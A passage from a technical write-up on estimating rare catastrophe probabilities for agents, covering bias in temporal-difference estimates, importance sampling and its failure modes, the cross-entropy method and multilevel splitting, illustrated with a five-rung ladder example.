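Suppose all the ladder's estimates start at zero, the learning rate is 0.01, and one run climbs all the way to catastrophe. Only the last move has a target above zero, so û(4) rises to 0.01 and the other estimates don't change. The next move from 3 to 4, which takes 10,000 episodes on average to occur, raises û(3) to 0.0001. A later move from 2 to 3 raises û(2) to 0.000001. The lower estimates rise above zero one rung at a time, each after a later move up from that rung, and the first nonzero estimate at state 0 is 1 in 10 billion. Storing the transitions and replaying them many times shortens the wait and brings online TD closer to the batch method.

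A constant learning rate also makes the effect of past catastrophes on the estimates fade. Suppose the bold agent's dangerous state has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per visit, and the learning rate is 0.1. A catastrophe raises the estimate to about 0.1, and each safe visit then reduces it by a tenth. After 66 safe visits the estimate is below the true probability, and the next catastrophe is on average 10,000 visits away. The estimate is correct on average over time, but it is too low on more than 99% of visits, usually by many orders of magnitude.

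More data does not fix this. In *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) study a simplified version of TD that draws a fixed number of new samples from every state in each round. Its estimates keep oscillating around the true values, however many rounds it runs. They prove that the variance of these estimates eventually becomes no higher than that of Monte Carlo with the same number of complete runs from each state. But the proof assumes fresh samples from every state, which an agent's own experience rarely provides.

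When the learner represents values as a weighted sum of features, a constant learning rate can also shift the average around which the estimates fluctuate. Zeng, Zhang and Shao (2026) point out in *Self-Normalized Inference for Constant-Stepsize Temporal-Difference Learning under Markovian Sampling* that a confidence interval can then have the right width but the wrong centre. They reduce the shift by running two learners on the same data, one at twice the learning rate of the other, and subtracting the faster learner's estimate from twice the slower one's.

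Even with perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities, repeated updating can be slow. *Inexact iterative numerical linear algebra for neural network-based spectral estimation* (Strahan, Guo and colleagues, 2023) relates TD to Richardson iteration, a classical procedure that repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the average estimate of the states reached one lag later. The ladder needs only five sweeps, because no run lasts more than five steps. In a system that wanders for a long time before it ends, most of the averaging is over states whose estimates are also still wrong. The number of sweeps scales with the mean time to an ending, divided by the lag time, so convergence is faster when runs quickly reach a safe ending. If there is no safe ending, the relevant time is the waiting time for the catastrophe.

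Strahan and colleagues tested this on a simulated particle moving at random over a landscape with valleys. After they deepened a valley between the two endings, the mean time to escape was around 100 lag times. Each sweep then leaves about 99% of the slowest-fading error, so reducing that error to 1% of its original size takes about 460 sweeps. Their neural network had not reached the correct probabilities after hundreds of sweeps.

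Subspace iteration corrects the errors that fade most slowly. It trains additional functions to represent the patterns of these errors, then solves a small set of linear equations to find how much of each pattern to add to the estimate. For the particle, one extra function was enough to give a good result after four rounds with it and ten ordinary sweeps. On a small protein-like molecule that switches between a left-handed and a right-handed coil, the method reached the mean switching time of about 56 nanoseconds much sooner with five functions than with one.

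Subspace iteration fixes slow convergence but can't make up for missing data. Strahan and colleagues scattered the particle's 50,000 starting points evenly over the landscape and used 6,910 short simulations of the molecule from 691 configurations. The estimated probabilities quickly got worse when they kept less than about a twentieth of those simulations.

### Sources of bias

A TD estimate can be biased, unlike a Monte Carlo estimate from a fixed number of episodes. The bias has several sources, and some remain however much data the evaluator collects.

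Initial values bias online TD's estimates until enough visits have replaced them. In 100,000 episodes, the agent visits state 4 of the ladder about ten times. If every estimate starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, ten visits leave the state's expected estimate at 0.46, while its true value is 0.1. Batch TD avoids this bias because it has no initial values.

A state that no run has visited has no estimate, so the program must supply a default. In 10,000 episodes on the ladder, there is a 63% chance that at least one run reaches state 4. If the default is zero, the average estimate there is 0.063 instead of 0.1, and in the 37% of logs where no run reaches it, the most dangerous state appears perfectly safe. The estimate at state 0 remains unbiased because it equals the failure count.

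Discounting makes the value understate the probability of distant catastrophes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe that is certain to happen in 500 steps has a value of only 0.7%. Keeping 95% of the true probability at that distance would require a factor of about 0.9999. More data doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from the definition of the value.

Noisy transition estimates cause bias even when each is correct on average, because the solution of the Bellman equation is a nonlinear function of the transition probabilities. Suppose an agent leaves some state with probability 0.1 per step, so it stays 10 steps on average. An evaluator who estimates the leaving probability from 100 observed steps and takes its reciprocal will get about 11 steps on average. If every step in the state carries a small, known risk, the estimated total risk is too high by the same proportion.

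*Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007) measured this effect in the records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order company. The researchers divided the customers into 100 groups, estimated the average future profit per customer from each group, and compared the results with the estimate from all the customers. At a discount factor of 0.98, the bias was 0.42% of the value and the standard deviation was 3.33%. At 0.996, the figures were 2.38% and 5.26%. The bias shrinks faster than the standard deviation as data accumulate, and in an earlier paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), the same researchers concluded that correcting the bias is not useful. That is probably right for common events with thousands of observations per state, but it is less safe for catastrophe probabilities, which need a discount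 factor of 1 and depend on states with very few observations. An agent that uses such estimates to choose its actions adds a further bias, because it favours actions whose risk it has underestimated by chance.

A state description that isn't Markov can cause much larger errors. Suppose that 1% of cars on the ladder have worn brakes, which the state description omits, and that these cars step up with probability 0.5 each time instead of 0.1. The true probability of catastrophe is then about 32 in 100,000, almost all of it from the faulty cars. If each rung gets 20,000 one-step trials, each with a car drawn afresh from the whole fleet, the average chance of a step up is 0.104 on every rung. Multiplying the five chances gives 1.2 in 100,000, which is about 26 times too low, yet the calculated relative error would still be below 5%. Counting catastrophes over complete episodes would be correct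 on average, because a car with worn brakes keeps them for the whole episode. Batch TD on the same episodes would also be correct on average, because its estimate would equal the one from counting.

The bias can also go the other way. Banushkina and Krivov (2025), in *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics*, explain that models of molecules based on too few variables generally make rare transitions look faster than they are. Banushkina and Krivov reduced this bias by including earlier parts of the trajectory. In a long simulation of a small protein that folded and unfolded repeatedly, their method gave accurate probabilities even with only one measured variable.

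However, including history in the state can reduce TD's statistical advantage. If the online shop's records distinguished checkout visitors by the page they came from, the runs would no longer pass through a common state, and TD would be no better than Monte Carlo. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance this loss against the bias from leaving out important history.

Function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula or neural network, introduces a similar error when it can't represent the true values. Zeng and colleagues note that even the exact solution of the TD equations then generally differs from the true value function. Suppose a network can't distinguish states 3 and 4 of the ladder and must give them the same value x. In 100,000 ordinary episodes, we expect 110 visits to the two states combined, of which 10 lead from 3 to 4 and 1 leads to catastrophe. The TD equation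 is x = (10/110)x + 1/110, so x is 0.01. This is correct for state 3 but only a tenth of the true value for state 4.

Restarting equally often from every rung, which helped so much with a table, changes this answer. Of the 40,000 trials from the two states, 2,000 now go from state 3 to state 4 and 2,000 end in catastrophe, so x = 0.05x + 0.05, which gives x ≈ 0.053. The estimate at the bottom of the ladder becomes 5.3 in 100,000, more than five times the true probability, and collecting more data in the same proportions would not correct it.

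## Importance sampling: how it works and how it fails

Starting runs on every rung of the ladder made catastrophes common enough to study. Importance sampling does the same by changing the probabilities within each run, then weighting the run to correct for the change. If the new probabilities are chosen well, 100,000 runs can be as informative as hundreds of millions of ordinary ones, but a bad choice can produce an estimate far from the truth with a misleadingly small error bar.

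### Weighting the runs

Let p(x) be the probability of a complete run x under the agent's ordinary policy and environment, and q(x) its probability under the proposal, the altered distribution from which the evaluator samples. Let F(x) be 1 if the run ends in catastrophe and 0 if it ends safely. The catastrophe probability is then

u = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × F(x), summed over all runs x.

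The second sum is an average over runs drawn from q, so the evaluator can estimate it from N such runs:

û = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. In a Markov chain, it is the product of the ratios for each step, where a step's ratio is its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal.

The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every run that could really end in catastrophe. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) states this support condition for failing runs only, so a proposal may leave out safe runs. If the proposal leaves out some kind of failure, the estimate will omit that part of the risk, however many runs the evaluator adds.

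The relative variance of a single weighted run is

(average weight of a real catastrophe) ÷ u − 1,

where the average gives each kind of catastrophe its true frequency. Dividing by N gives the relative variance of û. In ordinary counting every weight is 1, which gives the familiar 1/u − 1. Importance sampling therefore helps to the extent that it gives real catastrophes small weights, which means making them more likely in the test than in reality.

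Suppose the evaluator raises the probability of each step up the ladder from 0.1 to 0.5. A run now reaches catastrophe with probability 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, and each catastrophe has a weight of 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. The relative variance per run is 31, so 100,000 runs give a relative error of about 1.8%. Counting would need about 320 million episodes to reach the same relative error.

| Step-up probability in the test | Share of runs that fail | Weight of a failing run | Relative error with 100,000 runs |
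|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.001% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.031 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.00032 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 0.000031 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.00001 | 0 |

The weights depend on the true step probability. If it were 0.12 and the evaluator used 0.1, the estimate would be 2.5 times too low, with the same small error bar. On the ladder, anyone who knows the step probability could get the answer without sampling, by multiplying it by itself. In a realistic simulator, the evaluator may know the probability of each disturbance but not which combinations cause a crash, and samples to find out.

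### The zero-variance proposal

The last row of the table has no error because every run fails and all the weights are equal. Any problem has a proposal with this property, which is the ordinary distribution restricted to failing runs and divided by u. In a Markov chain, it chooses each next state with probability

q(s′ | s) = P(s, s′) u(s′) / u(s).

These probabilities sum to 1 because of the Bellman equation. Each step multiplies the weight by u(s)/u(s′), and the intermediate values cancel along a run, leaving u at the start divided by u at the catastrophe. Since u is 1 at the catastrophe, every run's weight equals the probability being estimated, and one run is enough. On the ladder, u(s + 1)/u(s) is 10, so the formula raises the step-up probability from 0.1 to 1.

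The formula is hard to use directly because it contains the probability that the evaluator wants to estimate. Cohen (2026) points out in *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* that the evaluator would also need to identify every failing run. The formula is still a useful guide because it depends only on ratios between values, so some algorithms learn a proposal from value estimates. These algorithms need some protection against estimates of zero, such as those a table assigns by default to unvisited states, because under the formula the proposal would never visit a state with an estimate of zero.

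### A route that the proposal neglects

Suppose the ladder has a second route to catastrophe, a direct jump from state 0 with probability 0.00001. The true catastrophe probability is now 0.00002, half from each route. An evaluator who doesn't know about the jump raises the step-up probability to 0.5 as before and leaves the jump at its ordinary probability. The support condition holds, so the estimate is still unbiased.

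In a test of 10,000 runs, however, there is a 90% chance that no run takes the jump. The evaluator then sees about 312 catastrophes, all through the ladder, and reports a probability of about 0.00001, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 6%. In the other 10% of tests, at least one run takes the jump, with a weight of 1, and the estimate is about 0.00011 or higher, more than five times the true value.

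The true relative error is 158%, not much better than the 224% from counting. Counting would at least have made the uncertainty obvious, since most tests of 10,000 ordinary episodes would contain no catastrophe. Adding runs to the weighted test shrinks its error bar faster than it reduces the chance of missing the jump. At 100,000 runs, 37% of tests still miss the jump, and the apparent error in those tests is 1.8%.

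The zero-variance proposal would take the jump half the time, but a much smaller boost is enough. An evaluator who knows that the jump exists can easily raise its probability to 1 in 100, which reduces the true relative error with 10,000 runs to 5.7%.

Evaluators often check their weights by calculating the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². It equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. The 312 failing runs all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 312, the best possible. For all 10,000 runs it is about 6,000, which also looks good. But the formula uses only the weights of runs in the sample, so it leaves out the jump, which has more than 3,000 times the weight of the other catastrophes but never occurred in the sample.

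Estimated variance has the same weakness. Suppose an evaluator stops once the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this is likely to happen by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even if the problem needs far more runs. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so this is an objection in principle. They suggest checking instead whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, for example below 1%. In the jump example, each failing run has about 0.3% of the failing runs' total weight, so a test that misses the jump would pass this check. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which one point has just over half the true probability but the proposal treats it as equally likely as many others.

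Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, prove that for sums of many independent terms, importance sampling with a poor proposal and too few runs either produces no failures or estimates the probability of only a subset of them. In the jump example, that subset is the catastrophes that happen by way of the ladder.

A search for failures can miss the ones that matter most. Cohen distinguishes the failing runs that are easiest to find from those that account for most of the probability of failure. Suppose one failing run has a probability of 1 in a million and 1,000 others each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. A search for the most likely failure would find the first, which accounts for only about 1% of the risk.

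### When the variance is misleadingly large

Large-deviations theory, which studies how unlikely events most probably happen, suggests sampling from a distribution that makes the most likely route to failure typical. Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, showed that as the event gets rarer, the variance of the resulting estimate can fall more slowly than that of plain counting, grow, or even be infinite. In all their examples, the event can happen in more than one way.

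The problem can occur even with a single random disturbance. Suppose the disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and causes a catastrophe if it is above 4 or below −5. The total probability of catastrophe is about 3.2 in 100,000, and 99% of it comes from values above 4. Shifting the mean to 4 makes half of all runs fail. But a failure below −5 now has a weight above a trillion, which raises the relative variance per run to about 10¹⁵, compared with 31,000 for counting.

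Those failures have a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁹ under the proposal, so no realistic test would draw one, and in practice the estimate would be only about 1% too low. If the lower threshold were −4 instead of −5, the relative variance would again be about 10¹⁵, but the estimate would miss half the risk. So an evaluator who knew the exact variance still could not tell from it whether the neglected route matters.

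Choi and Glynn prefer to ask how accurate an estimate is likely to be for a given number of runs. In a two-sided example like this one, they find that the shifted proposal is more accurate than counting below a certain sample size. Above that size, counting is more accurate because it starts to produce samples from the neglected side sooner.

### Long runs and the number of runs required

Weights also become less reliable as runs get longer. Suppose a disturbance occurs independently at each step with probability 0.1, and the evaluator raises this to about 0.187. The average squared weight for one step is then about 1.05, close to the ideal value of 1. Over 200 steps these averages multiply to 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. By this measure, 100,000 runs are equivalent to about six equally weighted ones. A typical run has a weight of about 0.001, and a few runs with enormous weights keep the average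 at 1.

This matters most when the extra disturbances have nothing to do with the catastrophe. If 200 steps with such disturbances come before the ladder, and the ladder uses a step-up probability of 0.5, the relative variance per run rises from 31 to about 550,000. Counting has a relative variance of 100,000, less than a fifth of that. An evaluator should therefore change probabilities only where the change makes a catastrophe more likely.

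Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general rule for the number of runs required. It uses a ratio for each failing run: the run's probability given that a catastrophe occurs, divided by its probability under the proposal. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over real catastrophes, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D. If the logarithms stay close to their average, about exp(D) runs are necessary and sufficient to estimate the order of magnitude of the catastrophe probability.

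In one example, they put the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin below 10⁻⁴⁵. This is impossible, because even 100 heads has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The correct value is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the proposal is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, exp(D) is only about 5, and 500 runs give a relative error of about 10%. The mistake makes importance sampling look far less effective than it is.

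The rule is less informative about the direct jump. With the jump left unboosted, exp(D) is about 900, but 10,000 runs usually miss half the risk. The ratio is 16 for catastrophes reached by the ladder and 50,000 for those reached by the jump, so its logarithms are far from their average. Chatterjee and Diaconis's full theorem allows for such a spread but leaves a wide range of sample sizes undecided. Beh and colleagues give an exact condition that resolves this. For a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, the estimate's relative error converges to zero if and only if the ratio for a randomly chosen real catastrophe becomes negligible compared with the number of runs. Here, that requires many more than 50,000 runs.

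### What the evaluator can change

An on-policy log comes from the true distribution, so all its weights are 1 and reweighting leaves the failure count unchanged. A log from a more reckless agent can be more useful. The evaluator weights each run by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and the environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both agents. But if no run in the log visits some dangerous state, reweighting can't supply the missing data.

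The benefit of new runs depends on which probabilities the evaluator can change. The cautious agent described earlier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a dangerous state and a 1 in 10 chance of failing once there; for the bold agent, the two figures are swapped. Suppose that entering depends on the agent's actions and failing afterwards depends on the environment. The evaluator can make the agent enter every time, raise the chance of failure after entry to one half, or do both. With 100,000 runs, the relative errors are:

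| What the evaluator changes | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| The policy | 0.9% | 32% |
| The environment | 45% | 1.4% |
| Both | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Changing the policy works very well for the cautious agent, but the same test with real vehicles would cause about 10,000 crashes. The method also requires the agent's original policy to have some randomness. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, any run with a different action in that state has a weight of zero.

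A simulator can change both parts, though many tests change only the environment. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) left the tested car's controller alone and made other vehicles cut in more dangerously, which shortened the evaluation by almost four orders of magnitude. They estimated the true distribution from 403,581 recorded lane changes. They fitted it in pieces because a single curve would mostly follow ordinary driving and could be badly wrong for the rare, dangerous cases, where a poor fit would make the weights inaccurate.

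### Remedies and their limits

A defensive mixture draws some runs from the ordinary distribution and the rest from the boosted one. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) explains that this limits the weights. If half the runs are ordinary, a run's probability under the mixture is at least half its true probability, so its weight can't exceed 2. The variance is then at most about twice that of counting, however bad the boosted half is. For the two-sided disturbance, the mixture reduces the relative variance per run from 10¹⁵ to at most about 63,000.

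The mixture doesn't help to find the direct jump, which still has a probability of 0.00001 in every run. About 90% of tests with 10,000 runs would still miss it and give an estimate of half the true risk. As Choi and Glynn note about a similar mixture, the ordinary runs contain no rare events at realistic sample sizes, and the weights of the failures in the other half roughly double. A defensive mixture is therefore an easy way to guard against enormous weights, but it does little to improve coverage.

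A mixture with a separate component for each route improves coverage. Glasserman and Wang's improved estimators give explicit weight to the less likely routes, and *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) also uses mixtures to handle their counterexamples. Such mixtures work well if the evaluator knows the routes.

For long runs, one can weight individual states instead of whole runs. Zhao and Chen (2025) tested this in *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* on two queues in series. They estimated the long-run probability that at least 16, 18 or 20 jobs were waiting in total, which ranged from about 5 in 10 billion down to 1.5 in a trillion. They simulated a busier system and weighted each state by its long-run probability in the original system divided by its long-run probability in the busier one. This avoids multiplying together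 a factor for every step, but the ratio is usually unknown, so they trained a neural network to estimate it.

The relative error was between 19% and 47% with the learned weights. With weights on whole runs, it rose from 57% for the most common of the three events to 324% for the rarest. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Zhao and Chen chose a system in which the standard proposal was already known to be inefficient. The network also learned the correct ratio only when the functions used to check it during training included a linear one. Because the network learns from the proposal's own runs, it can't correct for a route that those runs never take.

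*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) offers another remedy, which rules out infinite variance when the random inputs are normally distributed and the proposal is a mixture of normal distributions. Fitting such a proposal to observed failures can make it too narrow. For a standard normal disturbance that causes failure above 4, the failures cluster just above the threshold, with a variance of only 0.047. A normal distribution with that variance falls off so quickly that the weights of more extreme failures grow without limit, and the estimator's variance is infinite.

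Lorek and colleagues prove that the variance is finite if every component of the mixture has more than half the original variance in every direction. They caution that a finite variance can still be large, and that the condition guarantees neither a good effective sample size nor an accurate estimate from a fixed number of runs. For the two-sided disturbance, the shifted proposal keeps the original variance of 1 and so meets the condition, yet the relative variance per run is about 10¹⁵.

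Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, take a different approach and calculate an upper bound that remains valid even if the proposal is poor. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no higher than

û + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)],

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. A defensive mixture makes W finite. In their simulation of a car braking behind another, the bound approached the true failure probability at a rate close to 1/N, while a bound from counting failures approached it at about 1/√N.

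For rare catastrophes, the last term makes the bound loose. In the jump example, with a half-and-half mixture, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, that term alone is 0.0017. The bound is therefore valid even when every run misses the jump, but it is about 86 times the true probability. The rule of three gives 0.0003 after 10,000 episodes without a failure, and that bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/N as long as no failures occur. By a rough calculation, the certified bound becomes tighter than one from counting only when the sample is large enough for ordinary episodes to have produced about 100 catastrophes.

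## Reaching rare events in stages: the cross-entropy method and splitting

Importance sampling works well with a good proposal, but an evaluator who has never seen a catastrophe has little basis for choosing one. The cross-entropy method and splitting both start from near misses. The cross-entropy method uses each batch of runs to choose a better proposal for the next batch. Splitting keeps the true probabilities and copies the runs that have come closest to catastrophe. Both rely on a level function, which scores how close a state or run is to catastrophe. On the ladder, the obvious score for a run is the highest state it reached.

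### The cross-entropy method

The method goes back to an algorithm that Reuven Rubinstein published in 1997 for estimating the probabilities of rare events in random networks, according to de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. Rubinstein's original version chose the proposal that minimised the variance of the estimate. A modification from 1999 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which is often much easier to do. In outline, the method works like this:

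1. Use the true distribution as the first proposal.
2. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal and score each one.
3. Select the highest-scoring runs, usually the top 1% to 10%. These are the elite runs. If more runs than that ended in catastrophe, select all the catastrophes.
4. Refit the proposal to the elite runs, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
5. Return to step 2, until the elite runs are all catastrophes.
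6. Draw fresh runs from the final proposal and calculate the usual weighted estimate.

The refit in step 4 follows from one idea: make the new proposal as close as possible to the zero-variance proposal q*. In the earlier notation, q*(x) = p(x)F(x)/u, where F(x) is 1 only for runs that end in catastrophe. Let q_v be a proposal with adjustable parameters v. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from q* to q_v is

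D = Σ q*(x) ln q*(x) − Σ q*(x) ln q_v(x).

This is the same D whose exponential gave the required number of runs in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. The first sum doesn't depend on v, so minimising D means maximising the second. Substituting the formula for q* and dropping the constant factor 1/u leaves

maximise Σ p(x) F(x) ln q_v(x).

The remaining sum no longer contains the unknown probability u. The evaluator can estimate the sum from N runs drawn from the current proposal, as (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ) ln q_v(xᵢ), where w is the importance weight. In the early passes, when few or no catastrophes occur, F(x) is instead 1 for the elite runs.

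In a Markov chain, the logarithm of a run's probability is a sum over its steps, so each rung of the ladder can be fitted separately. Let v be the new step-up probability at one rung, A the total weight of the elite runs that stepped up from it, and B the total weight of those that ended there. The terms involving v are A ln v + B ln(1 − v), and setting the derivative to zero gives

v = A / (A + B).

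The new probability is therefore the weighted share of elite runs that stepped up. Many standard distributions have similarly simple solutions.

### Three passes up the ladder

Suppose the evaluator draws 10,000 runs per pass and refits to the best 100, the elite runs, breaking ties at random. If the elite runs visited a rung fewer than 20 times, the evaluator leaves that rung's probability unchanged. Without this rule, if only one elite run reached state 4 and it then ended safely, the refit would set the final step's probability to zero, and no later run could fail.

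In the first pass, about 100 runs reach state 2 or higher. All of them stepped up from states 0 and 1, so the refit raises those two probabilities to 1. About 10 of the 100 went on from state 2, which leaves its probability near 0.1. The elite runs made only about 10 visits to state 3 and one to state 4, so those rungs keep their old values. The expected results are:

| Pass | Step-up probabilities at states 0 to 4 | Elite runs reach at least | Catastrophes | Weight of each | Relative error |
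|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | state 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 316% |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | state 4 | 10 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | state 5 | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 3% |

The third pass gives an estimate of 0.0001 × 1,000/10,000, or 0.00001, with a relative error of about 3%. The three passes take 30,000 runs in total, whereas counting would need about 111 million for the same precision. Another refit would raise the last probability to 1 and produce the zero-variance proposal. This is possible only because the ladder's zero-variance proposal belongs to the family the evaluator is fitting, which is rarely true of a realistic simulator.

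De Boer and colleagues give an example where it isn't true. Five links of random length connect two points in a network, and the rare event is that the shortest route is at least 2 units long. Five passes of 1,000 runs raised the average lengths of the first two links from 0.25 and 0.4 to 1.69 and 1.90, but the third link's average only rose from 0.1 to 0.13. The refit barely changed this link, which had little to do with the event, and that helps keep the weights stable. A final 100,000 runs gave a probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with an estimated relative error of 3%. Counting took 100 million runs and about 2,000 times as much computing time to reach that precision.

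### How refitting can rule out a route

Adding the direct jump from state 0 to catastrophe, with probability 0.00001, makes the true risk 0.00002. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 runs in the first pass takes the jump. In that case, all the elite runs leave state 0 by stepping up, and the refitted proposal gives stepping up a probability of 1 and the jump a probability of 0.

Every later run goes up the ladder. The third pass gives an estimate of about 0.00001, half the true value, with an apparent relative error of 3%. A million more runs would reduce the apparent error to 0.3% but leave the estimate at half the true value, because refitting has broken the support condition and made the estimate biased. The hand-made proposal described earlier was better because it left the jump at its ordinary probability, so its runs would eventually have included the jump.

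If a first-pass run does take the jump, it has the highest possible score and joins the elite. The refit then gives the jump a probability of about 1 in 100, and around 100 runs take it in the second pass. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether any first-pass run takes the jump, which has a 10% chance of happening. De Boer and colleagues cite a proof that, for a class of simple models, the fitted parameters converge to the best ones in the family, but the proof applies to large batches. With a million runs in the first pass, about ten would take the jump and the problem would disappear, but an evaluator who can do that many runs has much less need of the method.

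Smoothing, a common precaution, moves the parameters only part of the way towards their new values. If each refit moves them 70% of the way, the jump's probability stays above zero and the estimate is unbiased again. But after two refits that probability is below 1 in a million, and a pass of 10,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of including the jump. Smoothing helps much more with routes that appear in some batches and not in others.

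Refitting can also produce the overly narrow proposals described earlier. Lorek and colleagues tested a staged method of this kind, which leaves out the weights in the early passes, on seven problems with between 2 and 100 random inputs. Without a limit on how narrow the proposal could become, the final estimate was zero or invalid in all 20 repetitions on four of the problems and in 19 of 20 on a fifth. When they set a lower limit on the spread of each component, no final estimate was zero or invalid, although they say their method may still miss whole regions of failure.

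### Splitting

Splitting is older, and Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 in work on particle transmission. Later versions include RESTART, which engineers developed for communication networks; subset simulation, which is common in structural engineering; and adaptive multilevel splitting, which Cérou and Guyader introduced in 2007. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) groups these methods together because they all keep the original probability distribution, while importance sampling replaces it.

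With levels fixed in advance, the basic algorithm is:

1. Choose a level function and a series of increasing levels, the last of which is catastrophe.
2. Start N runs from the initial state. Stop each one when it reaches the first level or ends safely, and record the fraction that reached the level.
3. Save the states in which the successful runs reached the level. Draw N starting states from them at random, so that most saved states are used several times.
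4. Continue each copy with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or ends safely, and record the fraction that succeeded.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the last level, then multiply all the fractions.

The product in step 5 comes from the ordinary rule for conditional probabilities. A run must reach the first level, then the second given that it has reached the first, and so on:

u = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(catastrophe | last level before it).

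Each factor can be much larger than u, which makes it much easier to estimate. With one level per rung of the ladder and 20,000 trials per stage, about 2,000 succeed at each stage. The product has a relative error of 4.7%, the same as in the earlier calculation with trials started on every rung. But here the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance how to put the agent on a high rung, because the successful trials at each stage supply the starting states for the next.

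### When the product is unbiased

The fractions depend on one another, since a lucky set of saved states affects every later stage. Working backwards shows that their product is still unbiased for any level function, provided the levels are fixed. Given the starting states of the last stage, the expected fraction of trials that fail is the average of u over those states. These states are drawn at random from those saved at the previous stage, so multiplying their average u by that stage's success fraction gives, on average, the sum of u over the saved states divided by N. By the Bellman equation, the expected value of that quantity is the average of u over the previous stage's starting states. Repeating the argument leads back to u at the initial state. If no trial succeeds at some stage, the estimate is zero, and any average over repetitions must include these zeros.

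Good levels are hard to choose in advance, so adaptive splitting sets them during the simulation. In its most common form, the evaluator simulates N complete runs and discards the one whose highest score is lowest. To replace it, the evaluator picks another run at random, copies it up to the moment it first exceeded the discarded run's highest score, and simulates the rest with fresh randomness. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N, and the process stops when every run has reached the final level.

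The levels can be set from the same runs that supply the estimate without causing bias. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved this for the case where each replacement is an independent draw from the runs that pass the current level. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, extended the result to the real algorithm on Markov chains, with any level function and any number of runs. Walter (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables*, notes that the estimate is biased if the evaluator picks a success probability for each stage, such as 0.1, and sets the levels at estimated quantiles. The evaluator can avoid this bias by discarding the k lowest of the N runs and multiplying by the surviving share,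 1 − k/N.

Ties cause much larger errors. Agents move in discrete steps, so several runs can have the same highest score. The correct procedure discards all the runs tied at the current level together and multiplies the estimate by the share that remains. When Bréhier and colleagues replaced only one tied run at a time, on a problem with a true probability of 120 in a trillion, the average estimate was 1.4 in a trillion, about 86 times too low.

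Another version of this mistake causes a large error on the ladder. Suppose a program with 10,000 runs also allows copies of tied runs, so a discarded run may start again from state 0. Each run fails nine times on average before it steps up, so moving every run off state 0 takes about 90,000 replacements. Multiplying by 0.9999 for each replacement gives an estimate of about 0.0001 for the first step, whose true probability is 0.1. The same error recurs on every rung. Walter derives a corrected formula for this case, which replaces the repeated multiplication with a single factor of (N − 1)/(N − 1 + r), where r is the number of repeated attempts at one level. With r = 90,000, it gives 0.1.

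*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations are also biased for continuous-time processes because they divide time into steps. An agent that acts in discrete steps doesn't have this problem unless its simulator approximates continuous physics.

### How precise splitting can be

For a given number of stages, the variance is lowest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. With m stages, each then has probability p^(1/m), where p is the catastrophe probability. If the stages are independent, the relative variance of the product is approximately

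m (p^(−1/m) − 1) / N.

For a probability p of 1 in 100,000, the relative variance is about 100,000/N with one stage, which is plain counting. It falls to 45/N with five stages and 22/N with ten, and approaches ln(1/p)/N, or 11.5/N, as the number of stages grows. Walter gives the exact relative variance for adaptive splitting with one replacement at a time, a continuous score and independent replacements. It is p^(−1/N) − 1, which is almost the same as ln(1/p)/N when N is large.

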